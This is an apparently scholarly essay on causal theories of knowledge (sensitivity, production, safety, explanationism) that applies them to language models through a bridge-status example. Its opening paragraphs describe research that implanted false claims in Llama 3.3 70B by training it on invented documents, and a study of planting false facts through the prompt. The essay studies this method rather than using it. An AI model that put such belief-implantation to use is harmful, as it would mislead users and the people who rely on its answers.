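Documents can also exist without a fact behind them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents about each claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The trained model often used the claims in tasks that depended on them indirectly, and often defended them in a debate with another model. Its internal states for these claims were often similar to its states for true statements. The method worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

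One invented claim was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. If Indonesia had happened to do so, the model would have given a true answer, and its internals might have looked much like those behind real knowledge, but the answer would have had no connection to the withdrawal. This case is like the copied report, except that the copying happened in training.

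Telling a model the claims in its prompt was less effective. Slocum and colleagues found that the model often gave up such claims under pressure, even when the prompt was carefully written. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model to accept the facts in its prompt helped, but not enough for the model to withstand repeated objections. An answer that rests on a report in the prompt may therefore depend on the course of the conversation as well as the content of the report.

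### Inherited and live answerability

Reynolds holds that an output is answerable to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. The system includes the language model and any records, tools, checkers and human reviewers that can affect the output.

He distinguishes two ways a mismatch can have such an effect. Derivative answerability is inherited from people who noticed errors and corrected them, because the effects of their corrections survived in the training text and then in the model. Live answerability requires a route by which a new mismatch can affect what the system is producing now. A model that learned arithmetic from a program that checked its answers had live correction during training, but afterwards it only inherits the results.

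Neither kind of dependence is the same as production. Suppose a newspaper hears that the bridge has opened and prints the story because the government had promised it would open on time. The editors would have printed the same story if the bridge hadn't opened. The opening helped to produce the article, and perhaps the answer of a model trained on it, but nobody was ready to correct a mistake. Reynolds makes a similar point about propaganda, which can leave traces in a model as lasting as those of careful measurement. For him, causal descent from a practice isn't enough, because the effects of corrections made against the facts also have to survive.

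Answerability is closer to dependence, and he calls it a counterfactual relation, but it also covers what happens after the answer. Suppose the copied report is on a website, and the office withdraws any report within minutes if drivers call to say it is wrong. The model's state neither depends on the bridge this morning nor came from it. The system is still answerable to some degree, because a mistake would lead the office to withdraw the report. Answerability also comes in degrees and depends on what counts as part of the system, whereas we asked whether one state depends on one fact.

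Experiments can partly answer whether training preserves past corrections. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would assign 50% of the probability to the correct solution. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment assigned it 59.0%, while the smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the models in that experiment assigned the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

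This fits the point about propaganda, since consistent errors survived training. But these were small models learning mathematics, and the correct answers did prevail over one false rule of a different type. Some evidence also suggests that models can learn which sources to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones after training on further data that agreed with the reliable sources.

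Live answerability doesn't guarantee that the system can repair its mistakes. For that, Reynolds requires what he calls corrective control, which has five parts. Applied to the bridge, they are:

- Information about the barriers reaches the system.
- The system can notice that the report disagrees with it.
- The check doesn't simply repeat the report's error.
- The mismatch is specific enough to show what needs changing.
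- The system can change its answer for the better in time.

A second website that copies its status from the same office would fail the third condition. The model might compare the two sites and find that they agree, but their agreement would not help it tell whether the status is correct.

Reynolds predicts that models that rely only on text will do well on subjects with plenty of stable writing, and badly on recent events, obscure sources and new measurements. They should also reproduce the general style of a field better than its exact quotations and author lists. He regards Othello-GPT as the strongest case of inherited structure, because the moves contain everything needed to work out the state of the board. He expects such internal models to be weaker where the text leaves out the relevant facts.

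The account also predicts which remedies will help. In a medical test he proposes, some questions require published guidelines and others require a measurement from the patient. Access to records should help mainly with the first kind, and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If records helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction between these routes. He admits that a simpler theory, on which a system does better when it has the relevant information, could predict the same results. The extra complexity of his account is justified only if it predicts the results of new combinations of tools and tasks better than such theories do. So far he has proposed the tests but not run them on real systems.

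Another proposed test compares a saved record with a live connection to the same source, both when the source changes and when it doesn't. For the bridge, one model would read a saved copy of the status page and another would read the page itself. Both would answer correctly while the bridge stayed open, but if someone closed it, the model with the saved copy would still answer that it was open.

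## How each notion sorts knowledge from lucky belief

A copied report that the bridge is open can be right even though it would have read the same if the bridge had been closed. Whether someone who trusts the report can know that the bridge is open depends on what kind of causal connection knowledge requires. Philosophers test such requirements by describing a case, asking whether the person in it knows, and checking whether the requirement implies the same answer.

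Smith's belief that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona counts as lucky under both dependence and production. He would have held it wherever Brown had been, and Brown's being in Barcelona did nothing to produce it. To choose between dependence and production as anti-luck conditions, we need cases in which they give different results.

### Sensitivity

When philosophers require a belief to depend on the fact, they call the condition sensitivity:

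S knows that p only if, were p false, S would not believe that p.

Fred Dretske defended a condition of this kind in the early 1970s. *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988), a shortened extract from Nozick's 1981 book, builds a theory of knowledge around it. To apply the condition, we consider only those situations where p is false that are most like the actual one. You can therefore know that there is a book in front of you, because if there weren't, you would probably be looking at a bare desk, not floating in a tank while psychologists stimulated your brain to give you the experience of reading.

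Nozick compared sensitivity with the requirement that the fact cause the belief. The two usually go together, but one can hold without the other in cases of preemption and overdetermination. Nozick thought that where they agree, the causal connection indicates knowledge because it makes the belief sensitive, meaning that the belief depends on the fact.

*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* points out that sensitivity deals easily with lotteries. Lottie believes from the odds that her ticket lost. If it had won, she would have reasoned the same way and still believed that it had lost, so her belief isn't sensitive even if her chance of losing is 99.99%.

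### Backups that never act

Nozick also described a problem case for his own condition. A grandmother sees her grandson running around outside and believes, correctly, that he is well. If he had been ill, he would have stayed at home, and the family would have told her he was well to spare her the worry. She clearly knows that he is well, but she would have believed it even if he had been ill. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, identifies this as preemption. The boy's health causes her belief, and the lie the family would have told is the backup cause.

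Production immediately and correctly counts her belief as knowledge. The boy runs about, light from him reaches her eyes, and she forms her belief. This process would be the same if her family never lied, so what they would have said makes no difference.

Nozick solved this by holding fixed the method by which the person forms the belief. His revised condition is that if p were false, and S used the same method to form a belief about whether p, S would not believe p by that method. The grandmother's method is looking at the boy. If he were ill and she looked at him, she would see that he was ill, so her belief is sensitive after all. Becker and Black (2012) argue that sensitivity is not a workable condition without this qualification. Beliefs that rest on several methods are harder to handle, and *Methods Matter* notes that Nozick introduced a further rule for them, about one method outweighing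 another.

Comesaña and Sartorio, in *Difference-Making in Epistemology*, consider another way to save the condition, which is to require that the belief depend on the fact it rests on. On a hot July day in Tucson, a man leaves a glass of ice outdoors. Two hours later, far away, he concludes that the ice has melted because he left it out in the heat. Unknown to him, a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that would have made him believe he had left the ice out even if he hadn't. Since he did leave it out, the device does nothing. Comesaña and Sartorio say that he knows the ice has melted, just as he would without the device. Yet if he hadn't left the ice out, he would still have believed that it had melted, and for the same supposed reason.

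A defender of Nozick can answer that remembering is one method and having a device force a belief on you is another. If he had kept the ice indoors and still relied on memory, he would remember keeping it indoors. But this answer works only because the backup uses a different method.

Barrington constructs backups that use the same method. If the grandson were ill, he might be sitting outside with a book, and his grandmother would look at him and think he was just enjoying it. If we describe her method more narrowly, as watching him play, an ill boy might play lazily in the sandpit and she would think he was tired. If her method is watching him run, an ill boy might run sluggishly and she might think he was getting fat. If we narrow it further, to watching him zip around, then he has to be zipping around in the imagined situation even if he were ill. She would have no way of telling that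 he was ill, so her belief fails the condition. Barrington concludes that no way of describing the method will solve the problem.

I think Goldman's 1976 notion of a perceptual equivalent works better here than Nozick's methods. A boy reading a book doesn't look like a boy zipping around, and the difference matters to the grandmother's belief, so the two aren't perceptual equivalents, just as the wolf and the dachshund weren't. An ill boy who zipped around would be a perceptual equivalent of the healthy one. Whether he threatens her knowledge depends on whether he is a relevant possibility, and he probably isn't if ill boys hardly ever zip around. Goldman separates the question of which situations look alike from the question of which ones matter, while Nozick has to answer both by describing a method. Goldman's theory still doesn't give us a rule for relevance.

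Holding the method fixed is like freezing the backup in the small bridge network. When we remove part r and keep part b at 0, the answer changes, and when we suppose the boy ill and keep the family out of it, the grandmother's belief changes. But a network comes with a list of parts, and b is separate from r. If the backup worked through r, say because a filter changed "closed" to "open" before r read the line, freezing b wouldn't help, and freezing r would freeze the thing we wanted to test. The boy with the book is this kind of backup, because it works through the grandmother's own eyes.

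Barrington suggests that Nozick's trouble comes from requiring the belief to depend directly on the fact. David Lewis required only a chain of dependence for causation, and such a chain runs from the boy's health to his grandmother's belief through what she sees. But chains of dependence also connect the enemy pilot's alarm clock to Suzy's bombing, and they don't help when both rocks are already in the air. A theory of knowledge that used them would have both problems.

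### Mixing the two notions

Beckers and Vennekens's definition, which combines production with difference-making, handles the grandmother case worse than production alone does. If the boy had been ill, his illness would have produced the same belief through the family's lie, just as the train would have arrived by the other track. So the definition doesn't count his health as a cause of her belief, even though she is looking at him.

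Comesaña and Sartorio defend the same principle for causes, but their proposal about knowledge avoids this result because it applies the principle to evidence:

E supports p, given certain background evidence, only if the absence of E does not support p given the same background.

The boy's running around supports the belief that he is well, and his not running around would not. The man in Tucson also meets the condition, because not having left the ice in the heat is no reason to think that it has melted. But this is a condition on good evidence, and Smith's evidence was good. Seeing Jones drive a Ford supports the belief that Jones owns one, and not seeing him drive one doesn't. So the proposal handles backups correctly but doesn't rule out Smith's kind of luck. Comesaña and Sartorio claim only that the condition is necessary for knowledge.

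### Ice, thunder and golf

Even without the device, the ice is a problem for sensitivity. If it hadn't melted, the most likely explanations would be a sudden freeze in July, or someone secretly adding a chemical to keep it frozen. The man is too far away to find out about either, so he would still believe it had melted. Comesaña and Sartorio, who take the example from Jonathan Vogel, say he knows anyway, if we can know anything by this sort of inference. Holding the method fixed doesn't help, because he would have reasoned the same way.

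Vogel later gave a similar example about golf, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. The fourth hole at Augusta National is 240 yards long, and nobody made a hole-in-one on it in the 2007 Masters. We can know before the next tournament that not all 72 players will make a hole-in-one there in the first round. If they were all going to, against enormous odds, we would still believe that not all of them would.

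A defender of sensitivity could say that the man in Tucson knows only that the ice has very probably melted, just as we say Lottie knows only that she very probably holds a losing ticket. But most people would say without hesitation that he knows the ice has melted, while denying that Lottie knows her ticket is a losing one.

The production requirement doesn't explain the difference as it stands, because the melting ice did nothing to produce a belief in a man who was miles away. We need Goldman's common-cause pattern, in which one thing leads to both the fact and the belief. By leaving the glass in the heat, the man caused the ice to melt, and his memory of doing so produced his belief. Lottie's case has no such common cause. The large number of tickets led her to believe that she had lost, but her ticket lost because of the way the balls fell. If that is right, the weaker form of the production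 requirement separates two cases that sensitivity treats alike. The golf example is less clear. The difficulty of the hole will make most players miss, and it has shaped the results that our belief rests on, but the belief is about what won't happen.

Knowledge of the future requires the same pattern, as with the man's trip downtown. In Barrington's example, someone sees lightning strike nearby and believes she is about to hear thunder. The lightning caused both the thunder and her belief.

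Dependence also has trouble here. If we remove only the thunder, she still sees the lightning and still expects thunder. Barrington argues that Nozick therefore has to reason backward and say that if there were going to be no thunder, there would have been no lightning, and she wouldn't have expected any thunder. To block this reasoning, Barrington imagines an official who authorizes a nuclear strike that wipes out a whole country. He knows that his friend Frank was there and concludes that Frank is dead. Nobody knows it, but a person could have survived by doing a few odd things, such as standing on their head wrapped in tin foil. The smallest change that saves Frank is having him do these things, because canceling the strike would save millions of others too. The official would then still believe that Frank was dead, so his belief fails the dependence condition even though he surely knows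 that Frank is dead.

The sensitivity condition also creates a problem when people draw conclusions from what they know. A woman in a coffee shop believes that she is in one. If she weren't, she would be somewhere like her office and would realize it, so her belief is sensitive. She also believes that she isn't at home in bed having a lifelike dream about a coffee shop. This belief isn't sensitive, because she would still hold it in the dream. So if knowledge requires sensitivity, she can know that she is in the coffee shop but not that she isn't dreaming in bed, although the first obviously implies the second. Defenders of sensitivity accept this result because they think we do know ordinary facts but don't know that skeptical scenarios are false. Most epistemologists think it is a reason to look for another condition.

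### Knowing that something isn't there

Production has its own difficulty with absences. A woman walks onto a station platform in daylight, sees that the whole track is empty, and believes that there is no train. She knows this, and her belief is sensitive, since she would have seen a train if there had been one. But on Hall's analysis an absence can't produce anything, so if knowledge required the fact to produce the belief, she couldn't know that there is no train.

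The natural reply is that something else present on the platform produces her belief, since the rails and the wall behind them reflect light into her eyes. The presence of bare rails can count as an event in Hall's broad sense. Goldman's principle about logical relations could then connect the rails to the fact she believes, since if the whole track is bare, no train is standing on it.

We can test the reply by adding a platform pillar that hides the far half of the track. She sees bare rails in the near half and, without thinking about the rest, believes that there is no train. She is right, but short trains often stop at the far end. The rails she sees produce her belief through the same kind of process as before, but now she doesn't know. The obvious explanation is dependence. In the original case, a train anywhere on the track would have changed what she saw, and now it might not. A defender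 of production can answer that bare rails in the near half don't imply that the whole track is empty, so the logical connection is missing. The reply survives, but it now relies partly on a logical relation, and production alone doesn't explain why she knew in the original case.

The reply fails completely when nothing from the scene reaches the person. Ruth's friend works at the station and has promised to phone her if the railway cancels her train. By eight o'clock he hasn't phoned, and Ruth believes that the railway hasn't canceled it. If her friend is dependable, we would ordinarily say that she knows. Her silent phone is a kind of positive state, but nothing at the station produced it, and the phone would have been just as silent if the station had burned down years ago. Her belief does depend on the fact, because her friend would have called if the railway had canceled the train. This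 is a case of double prevention, since a cancellation would have led to the call, and the call would have ended her belief.

If being well is just not being ill, then even the grandmother's knowledge is of an absence. A production account then has to explain her knowledge by the boy's running, just as it explained knowledge of the empty platform by the bare rails.

### A guardian who would erase the belief

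Simple dependence on the truth isn't enough for knowledge, even if dependence can explain what production can't. Hall mentions that his typing depends on a meteorite's not having struck his house a moment ago. Similarly, someone might believe on a whim that no meteorite has just hit her house. If one had, she would be dead and would believe nothing, so her belief is sensitive in the simple sense, but a whim isn't knowledge. Nozick's clause about methods rules it out, because if a meteorite had struck and she had somehow survived and consulted her whims, she could easily have had the same belief.

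Nozick's own counterexample is a man floating in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain so that he believes he is in a tank having his brain stimulated. If he weren't in the tank, he wouldn't believe this, but he doesn't know it, because the operators could just as well have made him believe anything else. Nozick therefore added the further condition that if p were true, S would believe it. The man doesn't meet this condition, since he could easily have been in the tank without the belief.

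The tank doesn't isolate dependence, because the fact also helps to produce the belief, as Nozick says. To isolate it, we need a made-up case. Every evening a machine puts one belief, picked at random from thousands, into Ada's mind. Tonight's belief is that there is a fox in her garden. A guardian who can see the garden would erase this belief at once if there were no fox. There is a fox, so he leaves the belief alone. Ada wouldn't believe in the fox if it weren't there, but the fox did nothing to produce her belief and only kept the guardian from erasing it.

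Ada fails Nozick's further condition too, because the machine could easily have picked a different belief on an evening with a fox. But suppose we change the machine so that it gives her the belief that there is a fox every evening, and the guardian erases that belief when there is no fox. She now believes that there is a fox exactly when there is one. Does she know that there is a fox on those evenings?

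Ada's belief isn't true by accident in the way that Smith's is, since a false belief wouldn't have lasted. She is lucky to have a guardian, but the bank teller was also lucky to see the robber's face. On the other hand, Ada has no more reason to believe in the fox than she would without a guardian. If someone asked her why she believed it, she would have nothing to say.

Ada's belief is connected to the fact in the same way as Ruth's. Ruth's friend would have phoned if her belief had been false, and the guardian would have erased Ada's. If we deny that Ada knows because only double prevention connects her belief to the fact, we have to deny that Ruth knows too. The clause about methods doesn't distinguish them either. If we leave the guardian out of Ada's method, the machine would have given her the belief with or without a fox. But if we leave the friend out of Ruth's method, she would have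 gone on believing that her train was running even if it had been canceled.

The difference seems to be that Ruth knows about the arrangement with her friend and relies on it. If somebody told Ada about the guardian and she had good reason to believe them, she could say, "It must be true, or I wouldn't still think so." I think she would then know, even though the causal connection would be the same as before. So the case gives some reason to doubt that dependence is enough for knowledge, but production isn't what Ada lacks.

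### When both are present

Sometimes a belief depends on a fact, and the fact produces it, but the person still doesn't seem to know. Before an exam, Barrington's student asks his roommate, who he thinks will be in the room above, to stamp on the floor if it starts to hail, so that he can move his car. During the exam he hears pounding on the ceiling, takes it for his roommate's signal, and concludes that it is hailing. It is, but there is no room above, and the pounding is hail on the roof. The hail produced his belief very directly, and without hail he wouldn't have had it.

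Barrington says that the student doesn't know, and notes that Goldman's 1967 theory can give the same verdict, because the student has the chain of causes wrong. But some mistakes of this kind seem harmless. In Peter Klein's example, someone remembers his secretary telling him on Friday that he has an appointment on Monday, when the secretary actually told him on Thursday. Klein thinks that he still knows about the appointment, even if he wouldn't have believed in it without the mistake about the day. The student's mistake about what made the noise is bigger, but neither production nor dependence determines how big a mistake has to be to rule out knowledge.

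The barn case is less decisive because people disagree about whether Henry knows. If he doesn't, production isn't enough for knowledge, and dependence can explain why he doesn't know only if a fake might have stood where the barn is. Nozick thought that one would or might have stood there, since there were fakes all over the district. But if the farmer who owns this field would never have allowed a fake on it, Henry's belief is sensitive. He could have looked at just as many fakes instead, so anyone who thought he didn't know will probably still think so.

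In Saul Kripke's version, all the fakes are red and some of the real barns are blue. Mary looks at a blue barn. If it hadn't been a blue barn, she wouldn't have believed that it was, because no fake is blue. But if it hadn't been a barn, it might have been a red fake, and she would still have believed that it was a barn. According to the sensitivity condition, she can know that it is a blue barn but not that it is a barn.

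### The cases side by side

In the table, dependence means that if the belief had been false, the person would not have held it by any method. "Shared cause" means that something else produced both the fact and the belief, and the fact did not produce the belief.

| Case | Dependence | Production | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith on the Ford and Barcelona | No | No | Doesn't know |
| Lottie and her ticket | No | No | Doesn't know |
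| Grandmother and the healthy boy | No | Yes | Knows |
| Man with the device, on having left the ice out | No | Yes | Knows |
| Man in Tucson, on the ice having melted | No | Shared cause | Knows |
| Thunder after lightning | Only if we reason back to the lightning | Shared cause | Knows |
| Frank and the bomb | No | Shared cause | Knows |
| Empty platform | Yes | Only through the bare rails | Knows |
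| Ruth and the silent phone | Yes | No | Knows |
| Ada and the guardian | Yes | No | Unsettled |
| Man in the tank | Yes | Yes | Doesn't know |
| Hail on the exam-room roof | Yes | Yes | Doesn't know |
| Henry and the barn | Depends on what would have replaced the barn | Yes | Disputed |

If the usual verdicts are right, knowledge requires neither dependence nor production. The grandmother knows without dependence, and Ruth knows without production. We could require at least one of them, but the man in Tucson knows with neither, so we would also have to accept a shared cause. The student in the exam has both dependence and production but doesn't know, so even having both isn't enough for knowledge.

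A defender of dependence can still use perceptual equivalents to set aside the family's lie and the boy with his book, and she gets the lottery case right without adding anything. The ice, golf and Frank cases are harder for her, because in each the person would have had exactly the same evidence if the belief had been false. She has to say either that we know much less by inference than we think, or that sensitivity is a condition only on some kinds of knowledge, such as perception.

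A defender of production can accept shared causes, as Goldman did, and this handles the cases of the ice, the thunder and Frank. He must then decide whether a productive chain can include absences. If he follows Hall and says it can't, Ruth doesn't know about her train. If he follows Beckers and Vennekens and says it can, Ruth's belief meets the production condition, but so does Ada's, since the fox kept the guardian from acting just as the running train kept Ruth's friend from phoning. He can still deny that Ada knows, but only by asking whether she understands how her belief came to be true, as Goldman did with the reader of the misprinted newspaper.

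## Conditions that add stability, safety or explanation

The student in the exam room believes that it is hailing. The hail caused his belief, and he wouldn't have had it otherwise, yet he doesn't seem to know that it is hailing. Some philosophers keep a causal requirement and add that the fact must not cause the belief by luck. Others require instead that the belief could not easily have been false, or that its truth explain why the person holds it. They are all writing about people, but this report extends their conditions to neural networks in the bridge examples and model tests that follow.

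### Causing without luck

De Grefte and Gebharter repair Goldman's 1967 theory by saying more about the word "appropriate". On their version, a person knows a fact if it is an actual cause of her belief under Woodward's rule, or if something else is a cause of both, as long as the causing isn't lucky. They define lucky causing roughly as follows:

X = x luckily causes Y = y if X = x is an actual cause of Y = y and, under most small variations of the circumstances, a different value of X would have caused Y = y.

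For Henry, X is what stands at the spot he is looking at, and Y is whether he believes a barn is there. The village has one real barn and 79 fakes, and the small variations are slightly different arrangements of the same buildings. If each building is equally likely to stand at that spot, a fake would stand there in 98.75% of the arrangements and cause the same belief. So the real barn caused his belief by luck, and he doesn't know that a barn is there. If the village had 79 real barns and one fake, a fake would stand there in only 1.25% of the arrangements, and he would know.

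The condition allows for harmless luck. Suppose a woman happens to find a reliable encyclopedia and reads that the Second World War ended in 1945. In most small variations she never finds the book and has no belief about the date. In those where she does find it, the book would have given 1946 if the war had ended then. No other end date would have caused her to believe that the war ended in 1945, so she knows that it did.

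The word "most" is a problem when the fakes are a large minority. Suppose 39 of the 80 buildings are fakes. A fake would stand at the spot in 48.75% of the arrangements, which isn't most of them, so Henry knows, although he was almost as likely to be wrong as right. With 41 fakes the figure is 51.25%, and he doesn't know. De Grefte and Gebharter could choose a lower threshold, and they allow that the threshold for a related notion, the stability of a causal relation, may depend on context. But they can't lower it to zero, because they want Henry to know in the village with a single fake.

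The definition also includes variations in which the person never forms the belief. Suppose Henry turned his head only because a bird flew past. In most small variations there is no bird, so he doesn't look and doesn't form the belief. A fake causes his belief in only a minority of variations, so he knows under this definition, even with 79 fakes around him. Counting only the variations in which he has the belief fixes this, and the woman with the encyclopedia still meets the definition.

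Another gap is harder to close. In most small variations of the case where the model read the one checked report, it would have read one of the dozens of status lines copied from last week and still answered "open". The bridge's status last week would then have caused the answer, and its status today would have played no part. No other value of today's status would have caused the answer, so under the definition the causing is non-lucky and the model knows that the bridge is open, though it seems at least as lucky as Henry.

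De Grefte and Gebharter think their condition improves on Goldman's perceptual equivalents. Their example is Cathy, who thinks all cats are dogs. In a place with many cats and only one dog, she happens to look at the dog, a dachshund, and believes it is a dog. No cat looks like a dachshund, so Goldman's theory counts her as knowing. Under their condition she doesn't know, because in most small variations a cat would have caught her eye and caused the same belief. They add that someone who thinks cats are dogs doesn't know what a dog is. But she wouldn't know what a dog is in a town without cats either, and there their condition would count her as knowing.

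As they admit, their condition also inherits the trouble that Woodward's simple rule has with preemption and overdetermination. The rule can handle the grandmother, because we can hold fixed that her family told her nothing. But suppose a letter from the family reaches her just as she sees the boy running, and they would have written the same cheerful letter if he had been ill. If we hold the letter fixed, she believes he is well whether or not he is. By the rule, his health is then not an actual cause of her belief, so by their condition she doesn't know that he is well, even while she is watching him run. A more sophisticated rule might avoid this, but philosophers still disagree about such rules. *What Does it Take to Make a Difference?* (2025), for example, argues that a recent definition by Andreas and Günther allows one event to cause another without being among its causal ancestors.

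### Safety

Safety is the condition that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. Unlike sensitivity, it ignores far-fetched ways for the proposition to be false. The man in Tucson meets it because a sudden freeze in July is too remote to matter, and so does the woman in the coffee shop who believes she isn't at home dreaming. Lottie and Henry don't meet it. Neither does the model that read the one checked report, if the bridge could easily have been closed.

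"Easily" also needs a threshold. John Greco asks whether a safe belief must be true in all similar situations in which the person holds it, or only in most. Requiring truth in all of them rules out some ordinary knowledge. In an example from Ernest Sosa, one in a million operators on a technical support line gives bad advice. A caller could easily have reached that operator, but if she reaches a good one, we would normally say she learns how to solve her problem. If most situations are enough, Lottie knows that she has lost, because she is right in nearly all of them.

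Bogardus and Perrin (2020), in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, argue that knowledge doesn't require safety. In one example, Smith has the world's most accurate clock in her office, but someone has left a radioactive isotope near it that will decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22. The clock is still working when Smith looks at it at 8:22 and believes what it shows. Her belief is not safe, because she could easily have looked a minute later and seen a frozen clock. It isn't sensitive either, because if it had been 8:23 she might well have believed that it was 8:22. Bogardus and Perrin think she obviously knows the time, because the isotope never affected the clock.

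Non-lucky causation gives the same answer. If the clock had frozen, the time would no longer have caused Smith's belief, so no other time would have caused her to believe that it was 8:22. But the model that read the one checked report met the condition through the same gap. If we closed the gap by requiring the fact itself to cause the belief in most small variations, Smith might no longer count as knowing the time.

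De Grefte and Gebharter have a different objection to safety. Someone guesses that the number of stars is even. Unknown to him, a guardian angel creates one more star whenever his guess is wrong. If the angel also exists in all the similar situations, the guesser couldn't easily have been wrong, but he surely doesn't know. The fit is in the wrong direction, because the angel makes the world match his belief. Safety doesn't exclude this case, because it requires only that the belief and the world agree. De Grefte and Gebharter say that a causal theory handles the case naturally, since the number of stars doesn't cause his guess.

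That holds for the first half of their theory, but they also allow knowledge when something causes both the fact and the belief. Suppose he tossed a coin, and heads led him to guess "even". The coin caused his belief and, by way of the angel, caused the number of stars to be even. If it had landed tails, he would have guessed "odd", so the causal connection isn't lucky. To exclude this case, they would have to require the common cause to reach the fact by a route that doesn't go through the belief. Goldman's trip downtown would still meet this requirement, because the man's intention would have taken him there whether or not he had told his friend.

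### When absence would have done the same

Carolina Sartorio accepts that causes make a difference, but not in the sense of dependence. She holds that

C causes E only if, had C been absent, its absence would not have caused E.

Suppose Jack and Jill plan to kill an enemy. If a friend of theirs wears a hat that morning, Jack will shoot, and if the friend doesn't, Jill will. The friend wears a hat, and Jack shoots. Wearing the hat led to Jack's shot, but it doesn't seem to be a cause of the death. Sartorio's principle explains this, because not wearing the hat would have led to the death in the same way, through Jill.

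Every case of dependence meets this condition, because if the effect wouldn't have happened without the cause, the cause's absence couldn't have caused it. Comesaña and Sartorio say that preempting causes plausibly meet it too. When an assassin shoots while a backup stands by, his shooting contributes something that his not shooting wouldn't have. This is clear if the backup was going to shoot anyway. It is less clear if the backup would shoot because the first assassin hadn't, since the first assassin's not shooting would then have led to the death, much as not wearing the hat would have. Beckers and Vennekens accept that consequence for Suzy and Billy.

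Their principle that something can't support a belief if its absence would also support that belief has the same form. A person can still reach the same belief in two ways. Their example is bells so loud that they temporarily blind anyone in front of them. Someone can know the bells are there by seeing them or by hearing them, even though hearing them prevents her from seeing them. If she hears them, her evidence is the sound, not her inability to see them.

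Comesaña and Sartorio use the principle to explain what is wrong with a suspiciously easy way of checking a source. Roxanne sees something that looks red, concludes that it is red, and concludes from this that her color vision didn't deceive her this time. If she does this often enough, she seems to have good evidence that her color vision is reliable, though she has never checked it against anything else. They point out that if the object hadn't looked red, she could just as well have concluded that it wasn't red, and again that her vision hadn't deceived her. Since the evidence and its absence would support the conclusion equally, neither supports it.

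Wielenberg (2015), in *Difference-Making and Easy Knowledge*, objects that this doesn't explain every such case. Suppose Roxanne has no idea whether her fuel gauge is reliable. It reads half full, so she concludes that the tank is half full and that the gauge matches the tank exactly. If it hadn't read half full, she could have concluded that the tank wasn't half full, but not that the gauge matched the tank, because it might have read full when the tank was nearly empty. So the evidence and its absence don't support the conclusion equally, although her reasoning is just as bad. Wielenberg adds that the principle may still be true.

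Comesaña and Sartorio (2015) reply in *Easy Knowledge Makes No Difference* that the objectionable conclusion is the general claim that whatever level the gauge reads, the tank is at that level. When the gauge doesn't read half full, the statement "if the gauge reads half full, the tank is half full" is true because its first part is false. That statement is an instance of the general claim, so repeated readings other than half full also support the claim. The reply succeeds only if such trivial instances count as evidence. A badly broken gauge would supply plenty of them, and Comesaña and Sartorio allow that exact matches might support the claim more strongly.

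A researcher could make Roxanne's mistake with the bridge. Every morning the model reads the report and repeats the status it gives, and the researcher records that the two agree. Even if they agree for a hundred mornings, she has no evidence that anyone looked at the barriers.

### Believing something because it is true

Bogardus and Perrin's own theory, explanationism, is that knowing something is believing it because it is true. The truth of the belief has to play a crucial part in explaining why the person holds it. To find what is crucial, they adapt a test from Michael Strevens. They start with everything that helps to explain the belief and remove details until removing any more would spoil the explanation. The details that remain are the ones that made the difference, and for the person to know, the truth of the belief must be among them.

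Suppose someone looks at a clock that stopped at 8:22 this morning, and by chance it is now 8:22 in the evening. She believes it is 8:22 because the clock shows that time, but the clock shows it because it stopped at 8:22 this morning. The current time doesn't help explain her belief, so she doesn't know that it is 8:22. A report copied from last year fails in the same way, since it reads "open" because the bridge was open then.

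Bogardus and Perrin compare Henry to a driver whose tire goes flat after a truck has spilled nails and screws all over the road. The mess on the road explains the puncture well enough that we don't need to mention the particular nail that caused it. Likewise, if fakes are everywhere, Henry believes there is a barn because he is in a place full of things that look like barns, and the real barn is no longer part of the explanation. This happens gradually as the number of fakes grows. Bogardus and Perrin see the lack of a clear boundary as an advantage, because people disagree about whether Henry knows.

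But the nail still punctured the tire. The spill explains why the driver would probably have had a puncture anyway, and the nail explains how this one came about. Hall distinguished these two kinds of explanation in the case where Billy trips and Suzy's rock breaks the window. If explanations can use either dependence or production, requiring a belief to be held *because* it is true doesn't settle which of them knowledge needs. Bogardus and Perrin deny that explanation is just a matter of what would have happened otherwise, partly because of preemption, but they don't commit to a detailed account of explanation.

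Their theory also allows knowledge without understanding of the connection. In a case from Alvin Plantinga, a brain lesion makes a man believe, without evidence, that he has a brain lesion. If the lesion also gives him many false beliefs, Bogardus and Perrin treat him like Henry. But if it produces only this belief, and does so because it is a lesion, they say he knows. Ada would presumably know about her fox too, since she still has the belief only because the fox is there. Anyone who thinks Ruth knows about her train only because she relies on her friend will find this hard to accept.

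In *A Defense of Explanationism against Recent Objections*, Bogardus and Perrin (2023) answer several objections, including one from Gualtiero Piccinini. In his example, a person who knows that the rat is on the vat tells a second person, who mishears and tells a third that the cat is on the mat. The third person mishears this and comes to believe that the rat is on the vat. Piccinini thinks that the truth explains the third person's belief, but that the third person doesn't know. Bogardus and Perrin reply that whether the third person knows depends on the kind of mishearing. If the two errors would always cancel out, the third person does know, just as a photographic negative reverses light and dark and printing reverses them back. If each person scrambles words at random, the original message made no difference to what the third person believes, so the truth doesn't explain the belief.

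Goldman's reader, who overlooked a misprinted "not", is a harder test. Goldman denied that the reader knew because he was wrong about how his evidence came about. He would still be wrong about this if the newspaper always inserted a "not" and he always overlooked it, but on the explanationist view, a sufficiently regular pair of mistakes gives knowledge.

Another critic, Dario Mortini, argues that the theory lets someone know one thing without knowing another that obviously follows from it. Someone looking at a real barn among the fakes can believe that *that object* is a barn because it is one, but believe that there is a barn on the hill because so many things nearby look like barns. According to the theory, he would know the first and not the second. Bogardus and Perrin reject the argument. Sensitivity has a similar problem in the case of Mary and the blue barn.

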